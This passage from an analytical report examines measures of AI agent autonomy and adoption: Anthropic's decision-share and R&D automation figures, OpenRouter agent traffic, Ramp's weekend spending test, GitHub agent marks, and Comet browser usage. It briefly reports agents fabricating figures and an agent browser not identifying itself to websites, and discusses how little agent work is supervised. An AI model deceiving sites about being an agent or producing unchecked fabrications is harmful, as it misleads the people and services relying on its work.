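| Reproduce the bug with a short script | Execution | Agent |
| Change one particular file | Execution | Agent |
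| Rewrite the date code in a particular way | Execution | Agent |

The user made two of the three planning decisions and none of the execution decisions, while the agent took all ten actions. In manual mode the user would also have approved six of those actions, but the decisions would have been the same.

In the study, people made about 70% of planning decisions and 20% of execution decisions. Anthropic concludes that people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it.

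These shares give every decision the same weight. Choosing which customer records to delete counts as much as choosing which test to run first, so the 30% of planning decisions that Claude made could include the most consequential ones. The list may also leave out some decisions. If an agent stores customers' addresses unencrypted and nobody mentions encryption, a model reading the transcript may not notice the choice.

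It is also unclear who makes the decision when Claude proposes a plan and the user types "yes". Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so accepting one is often a real choice, but some people probably accept plans as automatically as they approve commands. If half of the planning decisions credited to users were automatic acceptances, crediting those to Claude instead would lower the users' share from 70% to 35%.

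Anthropic reports that its classifiers agree with a stronger reference model on the majority of sessions. Majority agreement is a modest standard, and the classifiers and the reference model can make the same errors about what counts as a decision.

The 70% and 20% are averages over seven months, so they don't show whether people were giving up more decisions by April than in October. A monthly series would help only if it compared similar work, because the mix of work in Claude Code changed a great deal over the period.

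The study also covers only interactive sessions. A company that connects its complaints inbox to an agent decides once how to handle complaints, and the agent then interprets that decision thousands of times. In a session-by-session count, people would probably make a much smaller share of the decisions in this kind of use.

### How much work one prompt sets off

Anthropic also counted how many actions Claude took after each prompt (an instruction the user writes, not a request for permission). Some prompts led to more than 100 actions, and Claude wrote an average of 2,400 words per turn.

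| Sessions | Actions per prompt |
|---|---|
| All sessions | about 10 |
| User makes over 80% of execution decisions | about 8 |
| Claude makes over 80% of planning decisions | about 16 |
| User rated a novice at the task | about 5 |
| User rated an expert at the task | about 12 |

Claude tends to take more actions per prompt when it makes more of the decisions, but the two are only loosely related. Even when users made nearly all the execution decisions, Claude took about eight actions per prompt. Someone who saw only the number of actions could easily mistake a closely directed session for an autonomous one.

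The count also depends on how the agent works. An agent that edits 50 files one at a time takes 50 actions, while one that writes a script to edit them all might take two. A better model could therefore do the same job with the same freedom in fewer actions. Like the decision shares, these averages combine all seven months, so they don't show a trend.

Claude rated each user's apparent expertise on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they tended to correct Claude or be corrected by it. The rating applies to the task rather than the person's career, so a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar language would count as a beginner. Anthropic's example of an expert is an accountant who has never used the programming language Python but can say exactly which rules a Python script must enforce when it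 reconciles accounts.

The accountant's prompt may lead to more actions because the accountant has settled more questions in advance. A list of six rules gives the agent six things to program and test, and leaves it less to decide. Another possible explanation is that experts trust Claude with more decisions. Comparing the share of planning decisions that experts and novices make themselves would show which explanation fits better.

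Much of the gap also seems to come from differences other than expertise. After Anthropic accounted for the kind of work, the value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions per prompt. The four steps from novice to expert compound to about 41% more actions, compared with an unadjusted difference of 140%, from five actions to twelve. Part of the remaining link may exist because detailed prompts lead to more work and the classifier treats them as a sign of expertise.

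Users' contributions appear to affect the outcome. Among otherwise similar sessions, 15% of novices' sessions reached "verified success", compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Verified success means that a classifier judged the session successful and found hard evidence, such as passing tests. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of novices' sessions failed without producing any code, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

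Anthropic suggests watching whether experts' advantage over novices shrinks. If novices began to succeed nearly as often as experts, models might be making decisions that now depend on users' judgment, a shift that counting actions would miss. But novices might also catch up because they had started choosing easier tasks.

### The 1-to-5 autonomy score

The Economic Index's autonomy score measures how much people leave to Claude's judgment, but it doesn't list individual decisions. Anthropic's scale runs from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). Calculations and translations score lowest because the request largely determines the answer, while apps, games and presentations score high because there are many acceptable ways to make them.

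In the June 2026 report, about two thirds of Claude Code's 0.37-point lead over chat and Cowork (0.25 points) came from people delegating more of the same tasks. The rest came from differences in what people made. The gap was larger for scripts and code snippets, at 0.53 points.

An average gap of 0.37 could mean that 37 of every 100 sessions scored one level higher, or that about nine of every 100 went from no autonomy to extreme autonomy. The second would matter much more to anyone worried about unsupervised decisions.

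A gap of 0.26 points remained among conversations using Sonnet models, and a gap of 0.25 points remained when comparing the same tasks. The first comparison removes differences between model families, and the second removes differences in what people made. Removing both could leave a smaller gap, about 0.14 points if the two effects were separate and added up, and more if they overlapped.

Anthropic uses blog posts as its example of the same task being delegated more fully, with 13 rounds in chat and Cowork but one prompt in Claude Code. But the number of prompts doesn't measure how many decisions the user made. A writer who pastes in an outline, notes and a style guide has settled most questions in one prompt, whereas someone who types "try again" 12 times has left nearly every decision to Claude. A blogger who uses a script to produce posts would also generate single-prompt sessions, if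 the sample includes scripted sessions.

The published gap compares products during one period in spring 2026, so it doesn't show that either product became more autonomous.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

The clearest evidence of change comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. It includes a prototype R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a proposal by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The proposal breaks AI research into more than 60 tasks and rates how far AI has automated each one.

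| Level | Name | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | Nothing | Everything |
| 1 | Marginal | Helps occasionally, for example with looking things up | Work as they did before |
| 2 | Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drive the work and review everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | Does large parts of the task under close direction | Make the judgment calls and fit the parts together |
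| 4 | Leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct course and approve the result |
| 5 | Autonomous | Completes the task from end to end | Little or nothing |

According to Mint, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Soni puts the March share at 1% in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, so nearly all of the rise came within five months. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, so Claude collaborated on at least 64% without leading it. Anthropic found no area of work at level 5.

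"Leads" makes Claude sound more independent than the definition implies, because a person still supervises the work by making the high-level request and accepting or rejecting the result. In the Claude Code study's terms, an agent moving from level 3 to level 4 takes over most of the execution decisions and probably many planning decisions, but a person still chooses the problem. A Claude Code session in which the user gives four prompts and makes 70% of the planning decisions would probably be closer to level 3.

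Supervising a task also doesn't mean approving each action. Anthropic's monitor screened a billion agent "decisions" in August, but the word has a different sense in that count, and most were probably ordinary actions such as running a command.

The rise is large, but part of its steepness may come from dividing a gradual change into levels. Suppose "most of the task" means at least 80%. If Claude's contribution to a quarter of all tasks grew from 75% to 85%, the share of work it led would rise by 25 percentage points. A larger increase on the same tasks, from 40% to 70%, might not have changed that share.

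New work could also raise Claude's share of projects led, even if people kept leading everything they led before. If Anthropic completed 100 projects in February, all led by people, and in August completed the same 100 plus 35 new ones of equal size led by Claude, Claude's share would rise from zero to 26%. This is plausible in a laboratory where agents make it easy to run experiments that nobody had time for before.

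Anthropic's own models made the ratings from Slack messages and other internal work records. Epoch AI calls its own ratings on the same scale "quite subjective". Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks.

A model that always exaggerated Claude's role by the same amount would inflate the level but not the rise, as long as the same model and instructions were used for every month. A bias that grew over time would inflate the rise too. For instance, if agents wrote more of the work records, more of the credit in those records might go to agents. But the bias would have to be very large to account for most of a 25-point increase. When Anthropic changed the classifier for its Economic Index, the measured automation share moved by only four points.

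An outside assessment supports the view that Anthropic's research has sped up, though it doesn't verify the index. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's finding that the company was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. But Claude could make researchers much faster without leading any of their projects. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that METR had also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. If so, the 26% of work that Claude leads probably excludes much of the most important work.

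Outsiders can't check that conclusion in detail. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, who will monitor measures such as the automation index. These evaluators could test the conclusion by rating a random sample of the same work records without seeing Claude's ratings, and by asking the researchers involved who made the main decisions.

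## What token traffic, business spending and public code show

Most of the figures so far come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell the agents they measure. Outsiders can check these figures against traffic through the independent AI model gateway OpenRouter, business spending data published by Ramp, and the marks that agents leave in public code. OpenRouter earns a fee on what its customers spend, and Ramp sells software for controlling AI bills, but neither needs Claude Code or Codex in particular to look popular.

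### Agent and human traffic on OpenRouter

OpenRouter gives developers access to hundreds of models through one account, so it sees traffic to many competing companies' models. It identifies each customer's software by an API key, a code sent with every request. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, OpenRouter classifies these keys as agentic, mixed or human. It gives each key a weighted score based on seven signals, including how often the key's requests involve tool calls, the number of turns, and the length of the gaps between turns. *Agent Token Usage Surpasses Humans, OpenAI Releases In-House Chip Benchmarks* (2026) points out that OpenRouter hasn't published the weights, so nobody else can reproduce the classification.

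By this method, 6 February 2026 was the last day on which human traffic exceeded agent traffic. By 10 August, agents were using 7.3 trillion tokens and humans 1.4 trillion, both as seven-day averages. Agent traffic had grown about 14-fold since February and human traffic 2.8-fold, which is consistent with each group using about half a trillion tokens at the crossover. At those rates, agent traffic doubled roughly every seven weeks and human traffic every eighteen.

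The figure of 7.3 trillion tokens is almost certainly daily, though sources disagree and *Agent Token Usage Surpasses Humans* treats it as weekly. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* puts OpenRouter's total at about 250 trillion tokens a month. Agents and humans together used 8.7 trillion, which is about 260 trillion a month if the figure is daily and under 40 trillion if it is weekly.

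The difference affects how concentrated the traffic looks. *Agent Token Usage Surpasses Humans, OpenAI Releases In-House Chip Benchmarks* reports that one application, Hermes Agent, used 1.5 trillion tokens in a week, which it calculates was about a fifth of all agent traffic. If agents used 7.3 trillion tokens a day, or 51 trillion a week, Hermes accounted for about 3%.

Tom's Hardware notes that the agents' lead depends on how the mixed group's traffic splits between agents and humans, and calculates that this traffic grew 4.7-fold over the same period. The mixed group is probably too small to reverse the lead, because the agent and human groups account for roughly all of Sacra's monthly total. However, that total is rounded and may be for a slightly different month.

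Sorting by key also means that all of a key's traffic can change groups at once. If a company uses one key for both a customer chatbot and an agent that processes refunds, the key's score may cross from mixed to agentic as the agent gets busier. OpenRouter would then count the chatbot's tokens as agent traffic too. Some of the 14-fold growth may come from this relabelling.

Usage can count as "agentic" even when a person is supervising it. A programmer who approves every command still produces a stream of tool calls, so the key would probably count as agentic. The seven signals also don't establish whether a person or another AI system started the agents. Daniel Newman, who runs the research firm Futurum Group, read the same chart as showing that AI systems now use AI five times as much as people do, which would be true only if other AI systems had started the agents.

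### Why cached tokens are a poor count of actions

More than 85% of the agents' tokens were cached, meaning that the model had already processed the text at an earlier step and was reusing it at a lower price. The figure comes from the newsletter of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invested in OpenRouter. PPC Land's *Agents burn 5x more tokens than humans as Zapier traffic drops* reports the newsletter's explanation that an agent starts with a long prompt of instructions and background material, then adds to it as it works.

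The repetition follows from the agent loop described earlier, in which every request contains the whole conversation so far. Suppose a job starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code, and each step adds 1,000 more. The first request contains 10,000 tokens, the second 11,000, the third 12,000, and so on. For a job with n requests, the total number of tokens read is:

total = 10,000n + 1,000 × n(n − 1)/2

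| Requests in the job | Tokens read | New tokens | Cached share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 145,000 | 19,000 | 87% |
| 20 | 390,000 | 29,000 | 93% |
| 40 | 1,180,000 | 49,000 | 96% |

A job with four times as many requests uses eight times as many tokens, so token traffic grows faster than the number of requests when jobs get longer. If the typical job on OpenRouter had gone from ten requests to twenty since February, a 14-fold rise in tokens would have required only about a tenfold rise in total requests. If it had gone from ten to forty, a sevenfold rise in total requests would have been enough.

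Token counts can also understate activity, because an agent that summarises its earlier work and discards the original text uses fewer tokens for the same number of actions. Developers have less reason to do this as model prices fall, but long jobs often require it because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once.

The cached shares in the example are realistic. Tom's Hardware cites a call-centre consultancy that checked its own agents' use of Claude Code in September and found that 96% of the input was earlier conversation.

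Counting only new text greatly shrinks the agents' lead. If 85% of their 7.3 trillion tokens were cached, about 1.1 trillion were new, which is less than the 1.4 trillion that humans used in total. Some human tokens are cached too, since a chatbot rereads the conversation before each reply, so agents may still have been ahead. *Agent Token Usage Surpasses Humans* also gives a lower cached share for agents, roughly 70%, which it attributes to a different way of counting and which would leave about 2.2 trillion new tokens. Without the cached share of human traffic, we can't tell whether agents were ahead in new text, or by how much.

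The same problem applies to cost. OpenAI and Anthropic charge a tenth of the normal price for cached tokens. If no human traffic were cached, agents' bills would be 1.9 times humans' with 70% of agent traffic cached, and 1.2 times with 85% cached. *Agent Token Usage Surpasses Humans, OpenAI Releases In-House Chip Benchmarks* puts agents' bills at about twice humans', which it calls a rough estimate.

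It also argues that the traffic overstates useful work because agents download irrelevant files and keep repeating failed steps. This matters less for counting chances of harm, because each failed attempt is still an action. If an agent tries 50 times to delete something, any one of those attempts could succeed.

### One platform's customers

SaaStr's *Agents just passed humans in token usage* puts OpenRouter's share of the world's model use at roughly 1%, when the platform was handling about 28 trillion tokens a week. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers, and they favour cheap models. The agent figures come from Peter Walker, OpenRouter's head of insights. He writes in *The Current State of AI Tokenomics* that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, account for about 60% of the platform's tokens but only 26% of its spending.

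A platform with 1% of the market can grow quickly by taking customers from elsewhere. If a company moves its refund agent from Anthropic's API to a cheaper model on OpenRouter, OpenRouter's agent traffic rises even though the company is running the same agent as before. OpenRouter's total grew from about half a trillion tokens a week in January 2025 to 164 trillion in late September 2026, according to Walker. But agents and humans together used about 61 trillion tokens a week in mid-August, so either traffic more than doubled in about six weeks or the two totals don't cover the same things.

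The agents' share of traffic is less sensitive to the platform's own growth. Excluding the mixed group, it rose from 50% in early February to 84% in August. The share would also rise if agents were more likely than chatbots to switch to OpenRouter, which is plausible because people with large token bills have more to gain from a cheaper model. Holidays may also have reduced human use in August.

The growth was also uneven, with dips in April and July. Measuring from a peak to one of those dips would show agent use shrinking, so the seven-week doubling time describes one six-month period and is a poor basis for a forecast.

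### Ramp's Sunday test

Agents, unlike people, don't need to rest at weekends. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and pays bills for more than 70,000 US businesses, used this difference to look for agents that work on their own. Its research group, Ramp Economics Lab, published *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* on 30 November 2026, concluding that people still direct and supervise most of the AI use that businesses pay for.

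In their note, the economists Ara Kharazian and Ryan Stevens compared businesses' token use on each day of the week with their ordinary card spending. They reasoned that if a growing share of the work were autonomous, token use should spread more evenly across the week and the weekend's share should rise. Instead, Sunday's share of weekly tokens fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Sunday's share of card transactions was 6.5%. These figures appear in an article that Freedom Bunker reposted.

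A simple model turns these percentages into an estimate of autonomous use. Suppose a share a of all token use runs evenly through the week, which puts one seventh of it, or 14.3%, on Sunday. Suppose the rest follows card spending. Sunday's share is then:

Sunday's share = 14.3a + 6.5(1 − a)

For the third quarter of 2026, this gives a slightly below zero, so no round-the-clock use at all. For late 2025 it gives 42%.

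The model is probably wrong for at least one of the two periods. Together, its two answers would mean that businesses had agents running day and night for two fifths of their AI use in 2025 and then switched them all off, in a year when OpenAI, Anthropic and OpenRouter all reported rapid growth in agent use.

Some of the Sunday work above the level of card spending is probably not automated, because an enthusiast who codes with an AI tool seven days a week produces the same even pattern as an unattended agent. Such people were probably more common among the early customers. Ramp's *Our data shows San Francisco tech workers are working Saturdays* found that in the first eight months of 2025, San Francisco businesses' spending on restaurants, delivery and takeout had shifted towards Saturday afternoons and evenings compared with a year earlier. This is only partial evidence of seven-day work,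 because the article describes a schedule known as 996, 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week, which leaves Sunday free.

The sample may also have changed. Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI thesis* says that the group's daily token data come from Ramp's product for managing token spending, which Ramp dates to 2026, and that these businesses lean more towards technology than those in its usual index. If the Sunday figures come from the same source, which seems likely because they require daily data, the 2025 figures must come from records that customers brought with them or from a small group of early users. The businesses behind the 9.8% might then be quite different from those behind the 6.3%.

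A change of that kind could produce the whole fall. Suppose enthusiasts do 12% of their weekly AI use on Sundays and ordinary office workers do 5%. If enthusiasts' share of tokens fell from 69% to 19%, Sunday's share would fall from 9.8% to 6.3% without anyone changing their habits or using an agent. Tracking the same businesses through both periods would show whether this happened.

### How much round-the-clock use could the Sunday figures hide?

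The 2026 result also depends heavily on card spending being a good guide to when people work. Businesses' card transactions include hotel bills, meals on trips and automatic subscription renewals, which can all fall on a Sunday when the office is empty. If people start less of their AI work on Sundays than card spending suggests, some of the 6.3% must come from something else.

The table repeats the calculation with lower values for Sunday's share of the work that people start.

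| Sunday's share of use that people start | Round-the-clock use, late 2025 | Round-the-clock use, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5% (same as card spending) | 42% | None |
| 5% | 52% | 14% |
| 3% | 60% | 29% |
| 0% | 69% | 44% |

The last row gives the largest share of business AI use that could have run evenly all week. In 2026 it was 44%, assuming no person used an AI tool on a Sunday. Any more would have pushed Sunday's share of the total above 6.3%. So most business AI use did not run evenly around the clock, but the share that did could be anywhere from none to 44%.

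Round-the-clock use still falls as a share of all tokens in every row, but the amount may have grown. In the row for 3%, the share drops from 60% to 29%, so the amount would have grown if the total number of tokens more than doubled over the year. The same applies to Sunday traffic. If weekly tokens grew fivefold, a fall in Sunday's share from 9.8% to 6.3% would mean that Sunday's tokens more than tripled.

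Much unattended work wouldn't show up in Sunday token traffic because it happens on weekdays. The article on Freedom Bunker gives the example of a developer who starts an agent at ten on a Tuesday morning, leaves it to work alone for two hours, and looks at the result over lunch. The database job described earlier in this report, which ran for 40 minutes without a pause, would also count as office-hours use.

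Agents that start automatically can also follow the working week. If a company connects its complaints inbox to an agent and most of its customers are other businesses, complaints will arrive mostly from Monday to Friday, and the agent's weekly pattern of token use will look like an employee's.

Ramp's conclusion that employees start most AI use in working hours is better supported than its conclusion that they supervise it, because the day of the week doesn't show whether anybody was watching. The time of day would help a little, since an agent launched at five in the afternoon and still running at midnight is probably unsupervised. The best evidence would be the time between a person's last input and each agent action, which only the tools' developers can measure.

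The Sunday figures count against one claim Kharazian and Stevens had in mind, that businesses already run "software factories" that build programs day and night without staff. If such factories accounted for most business use, usage on Sunday would be much closer to usage on Tuesday.

### Flat spending, rising volume

Ramp's spending data seemed to show another kind of slowdown. Businesses' spending on tokens rose 42% in July 2026 but only 1.5% across August and September, according to UA.News' *Spending on AI tokens rose only 1.5% in August–September*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Ramp Economics Lab's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) puts October's rise in AI spending at 1.65%.

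Spending rose by only 1.65% in the month to October, but the average price of a million tokens fell by 21%, so that spending bought about 29% more tokens. Agents were therefore not doing less. Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* had already ruled out a seasonal lull as the reason for flat spending in August and September, because token volumes rose in those months. It attributes the flat spending mainly to falling prices, and also to models that need fewer tokens or do the same job at a lower price.

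Businesses used more AI, but the amount they paid for it stopped growing for a while. Eric Glyman, Ramp's co-chief executive, said that "Jevons paradox broke", but the paradox is about total use, which may rise when a resource becomes cheaper or more efficient to use. The pause in spending growth matters more to Anthropic's investors than to anyone counting agents' actions.

Average prices can fall for several reasons, which don't all have the same implications for agent activity. UA.News reports that OpenAI halved the list price of two models in September and that Anthropic also made large cuts. Customers also switched to cheaper models. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls* covers another gateway, where volume grew by 59% in July, spending grew by 37%, and the average price fell by 13.6%. Vercel found that the price would have stayed about the same if customers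 had kept June's mix of models.

Caching could lower the average price even if list prices and model choices stayed the same. If cached tokens cost a tenth as much as others, a rise in their share from 70% to 79% would cut the average price of input by about 22%, slightly more than the fall Ramp recorded in October. Ramp's volumes probably include cached tokens, since it tracks them and treats them as a sign of agent use in another note. If so, a shift from chat to agents would appear as rising volume and falling prices, which is the pattern in the data. Separate volume and spending figures for cached and new tokens would show how much of the pattern comes from caching.

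Spending is also very concentrated. Ramp Economics Lab calculates that 1% of businesses (about 700 in a sample of 70,000) account for 80% of what Ramp's customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic, and that most of these are venture-backed firms in technology, finance and technical services. The median firm spends about $16 per employee a month, compared with about $10,200 for the median firm in the top 1%. If a few dozen of those top firms set budget limits in the same month, total spending could stall while agent use kept spreading elsewhere.

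The stall may already be over. Token spending rose 8.9% between 23 September and 23 October, and in the week ending 15 November it was 12% higher than a month earlier, on 27% more tokens. Figures for such short periods fluctuate too much to establish a new trend, but these increases make it risky to draw conclusions from two flat months.

### Marks in public code

Researchers can count signs of agent use in GitHub's public projects without data from AI companies, and anyone can check their counts. These signs include co-author lines that name an agent, files of instructions written for a particular agent, and changes made from an agent's own account.

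A co-author line shows that an agent worked on a change, but not how much of it the agent wrote. An instruction file is weaker evidence, because it shows only that somebody prepared the project for an agent, and it stays there even if that person stops using the tool a week later.

Much agent work leaves no trace in public code. Users can turn off or delete the co-author line that credits an agent, and a programmer can save an agent's changes under their own name. Public projects also exclude nearly everything companies write for themselves, including most of the code Claude writes at Anthropic. Agents that answer customers, sort files or look things up may never produce code.

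Demirer and colleagues also have records of developers' use of AI tools, so they can identify someone who uses an agent even if no signature appears in the code. But this requires data from the tool's maker, so people without that data cannot repeat the count.

The share of GitHub projects with visible agent activity has reportedly more than doubled since late 2025. This fits the growth in Codex users that OpenAI has announced, but it can't confirm the size of that growth, because a project in which an agent fixed one spelling mistake counts the same as one in which agents made 10,000 changes.

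The measured share can also double for reasons that have little to do with adoption. Suppose agents are active in 40% of projects throughout, but only a quarter of those projects carry a mark at first, so the measured share is 10%. If a popular agent then starts signing its work by default and half of them carry a mark, the measured share rises to 20%. New projects can also raise the share. If agents make it easy to start a project in an afternoon, many new projects will have agent activity from their first day, and the overall share will rise even if no established project has adopted an agent. Following one agent whose signing rules stayed the same would remove the first problem, and reporting established projects separately would remove the second.

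Public code measures agents' actions even less directly than tokens do. In the invoice repair, the agent took ten actions and saved one set of changes. A job of 200 actions might also end in one saved set, or in none if the programmer rejected the result. The number of saved sets can therefore stay the same while agents take more actions for each one, and it also depends on how much work people have time to review.

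### Do the three checks conflict?

OpenRouter and Ramp define agent activity differently, which helps explain why OpenRouter's figures show agents overtaking humans while Ramp found no sign of autonomous AI. OpenRouter classifies an API key as agentic by how its software behaves, regardless of who started it. Ramp looked for work that continues after staff have gone home. A programmer who runs three agents every weekday therefore adds to OpenRouter's count without affecting Ramp's.

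Ramp's and OpenRouter's data also cover different customers. Ramp's product collects usage from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Gemini and Cursor, while most of OpenRouter's tokens go to open-weight models. Ramp's businesses paid an average of $0.68 per million tokens in early September, and OpenRouter's customers paid $0.14 in late September. Anyone running an agent around the clock has a strong reason to choose cheaper models, so Ramp may have failed to find such agents because they run on services its product doesn't cover. This can explain only so much among ordinary businesses, because in July only 6.1% of those using AI paid for platforms that serve open-weight models.

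The growth in public code could come from programmers working with agents or from scheduled jobs that run agents unattended, because both can leave the same co-author line on a commit.

The three checks are compatible, and together they suggest that growth has come mainly from people starting many more agents during the working day and from each agent doing more before it stops. They give much less support to the idea that large numbers of agents now run without anyone starting them, though none of the checks could rule it out. OpenRouter could reduce the uncertainty with data it already has, by publishing separate figures for the share of agent traffic and the share of human traffic that fall on Sundays.

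## How far agents have spread beyond programming

Public code shows only what agents do for programmers. The broadest evidence for other fields is still Anthropic's February 2026 study of nearly a million sampled API actions. Software engineering made up almost half of them. The rest included business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce, each with no more than a few percent of the total.

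Slightly more than half of the actions fell outside software engineering, so The Decoder's headline claim that agents "barely exist anywhere else" goes too far. However, the classifier may have been unable to place some of those actions in any field.

Sampling by action also makes programming look larger than it would in a count of jobs. The invoice repair took ten actions, while an agent that looks up an order and refunds it takes two. If programming jobs take k times as many actions as other jobs and make up half of all actions, their share of jobs is:

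share of jobs = 1 / (1 + k)

With the invoice and refund examples, k is five, so programming would account for about 17% of jobs. The real ratio is unknown.

Anthropic's customers may also do more programming than other companies' customers, so other providers' traffic could look quite different. In a 2026 survey by JetBrains, which makes programming software, Claude Code was the most widely adopted AI coding tool at work, according to the technology site ITWeb. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools built for agents, notes that existing research focuses on US platforms, with little evidence from Chinese ones.

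### Is programming a good guide to other fields?

Software is unusually easy to check because a programmer can run the agent's code, and the agent can often run the tests itself and fix whatever fails. Anthropic warns that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take a lot of effort, so people may be slower to trust agents there.

Suppose a job takes four hours by hand, and an agent gets it wrong one time in five, in which case a person has to redo it. With delegation, the person spends time checking the work, plus an average of 48 minutes redoing failed jobs. If a test suite reveals any mistake within ten minutes, the total is about an hour. If an accountant needs three and a half hours to retrace every figure, the total is 4.3 hours with an equally accurate agent, which is longer than doing the job by hand.

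*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared agents with human workers on tasks chosen to represent 287 US occupations that use computers. The agents worked 88–97% faster and cost 90–96% less, but their work was worse, and some of it contained fabrications. These take effort to find because an invented figure looks real until someone checks the source. Newer models may fabricate less, but users still have to check the work to know whether they do.

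Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* gives an example from research. Andrew Hall, a Stanford professor, asked Claude Code to update a paper on voting by mail that he had published five years earlier. The agent gathered new data, ran the analyses and drafted a new paper with little prompting. A graduate student Hall then hired to audit the work found that the agent had missed some of the data and miscoded some. Hall concluded that the agent needed close oversight by someone with PhD-level training.

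Agents may still spread in these fields even if their work is expensive to check, because people can skip the check. Most professors, for example, don't hire an auditor. Programmers already approve nearly every command their agents propose, but they have tests to catch some of the mistakes afterwards. If agents spread to work without such tests and people supervise them in the same way, more of the errors will go unnoticed.

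### Other work in Claude Code

Agents built for programming now do other work too. For its study of expertise, Anthropic labelled each interactive Claude Code session with the one activity that best described it. The table's last column shows what the shares would mean if total sessions had doubled, which is plausible because the number of users doubled in early 2026 alone.

| Activity | October 2025 | April 2026 | April sessions for every 100 in October, if the total doubled |
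|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing broken code | 33% | 19% | 38 |
| Operating software | 14% | 21% | 42 |
| Writing and data analysis | about 10% | about 20% | about 40 |
| Everything else | about 43% | about 40% | about 80 |

The share of sessions spent fixing code fell substantially, but on this assumption agents still fixed slightly more code in April than in October. The share may have fallen because better models write code with fewer bugs, or because new users brought different work.

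Operating software means deploying and configuring programs, running automated pipelines, and monitoring systems. This is still technical work, so its growth doesn't show that agents have moved into other professions. But it may bring more risk than its share of agent activity suggests, because a mistake in the settings of a live system can affect customers immediately, whereas a reviewer can catch a mistake in an edited file before it takes effect.

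The doubling in writing and data analysis is better evidence of a spread beyond programming, although some of this work may be programmers' own presentations and reports. Anthropic could also infer users' occupations in about 70% of sessions. Outside software, the fastest-growing groups were management, sales and legal occupations.

People in these jobs often use Claude Code to program, so some of the spread beyond programmers consists of people programming who hadn't done it before. For example, a lawyer who builds a script to find missing clauses in a folder of contracts counts as a legal user doing software work. In sessions that produced code, people outside software occupations reached verified success 29% of the time, compared with 34% for people in them.

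### Non-developers in Codex

Johnston and colleagues sort Codex users into developers, general knowledge workers and personal users, according to the kind of request each person made most often. They combine the last two groups as non-developers, and find that this group has grown faster than developers since 1 August 2025, relative to each group's size on that date.

Such large multiples are possible because the starting number was small. In August 2025, Codex was a four-month-old tool designed for software development, and its first release had worked only from the command line. Growth from 1,000 users to 100,000, for example, is a hundredfold increase but adds far fewer people than growth from 500,000 to a million.

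The method may also exaggerate the growth. Johnston and colleagues labelled users by their requests in the 30 days before 11 June 2026 and applied those labels to earlier months. Anyone who stopped using Codex before that period would have no label, so the August count seems to omit them. If 60% of August's non-developers had left, the growth multiple for non-developers would be 2.5 times its true value. The problem also affects developers, but probably less if they were more likely to keep using Codex.

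According to OpenAI figures reported by Axios, knowledge workers made up about a fifth of Codex's five million weekly users in June, or roughly one million, and their number was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers. If nearly all the other users were developers, the number of knowledge workers would have to grow four times as fast to add as many new users as developers did.

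Use also varies widely within a profession. Among legal staff at the organisations where Johnston and colleagues could see job titles, Codex produced 17.6% of the group's combined output tokens from Codex and ChatGPT, but its share for the average person was only 1.9%. A few lawyers used it heavily, while most didn't use it at all. For engineers, the two figures were 88.3% and 26.8%.

Office staff can change their habits quickly when an employer pushes for it, though few firms offer conditions as favourable as OpenAI's. In its legal and recruiting teams, Codex's share of output tokens was close to zero in January 2026. It reached about 20% by early April and about 75% within another month, while the company was running training sessions.

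### Agents that click and type

Browser and computer-use agents click and type in ordinary websites and programs, so they can work where developers haven't built a connection for them. Early versions were hard to use. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) had 31 people try typical tasks on two of them, OpenAI's Operator and Manus. Participants were generally impressed, but their expectations often didn't match what the agents could do.

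The largest study from that period covers Comet, a browser with a built-in agent from the AI search company Perplexity. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) analysed hundreds of millions of interactions from July to October 2025. Five of the six researchers worked for Perplexity. Half of all requests to the agent came in the last three weeks of those months, after Perplexity had opened Comet to everyone.

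Productivity tasks, such as editing documents and managing accounts, made up 36% of requests. Learning and research made up 21%, media 16% and shopping 10%. People used the agent for personal purposes in 55% of requests and for their jobs in 30%.

Programming was not among the leading uses of Comet, and GitHub accounted for less than 2% of requests, even though software engineers were the largest occupational group among its users. Presumably they programmed in other tools. The measured share of agent activity in each field therefore depends heavily on which product researchers study, and neither Anthropic's API nor Comet represents agents in general.

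The first people to get Comet made nine times as many agent requests each as those who got it at the general release in October, but they also had about five times as long to use it. The gap per day may be less than twofold, although Yang and colleagues present the ninefold gap as a difference in how intensively people used the agent.

Websites cannot easily measure agent activity. If an agent looks like a person using an ordinary browser, the site will record its visits as human. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent.

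### How long these agents work, and who approves

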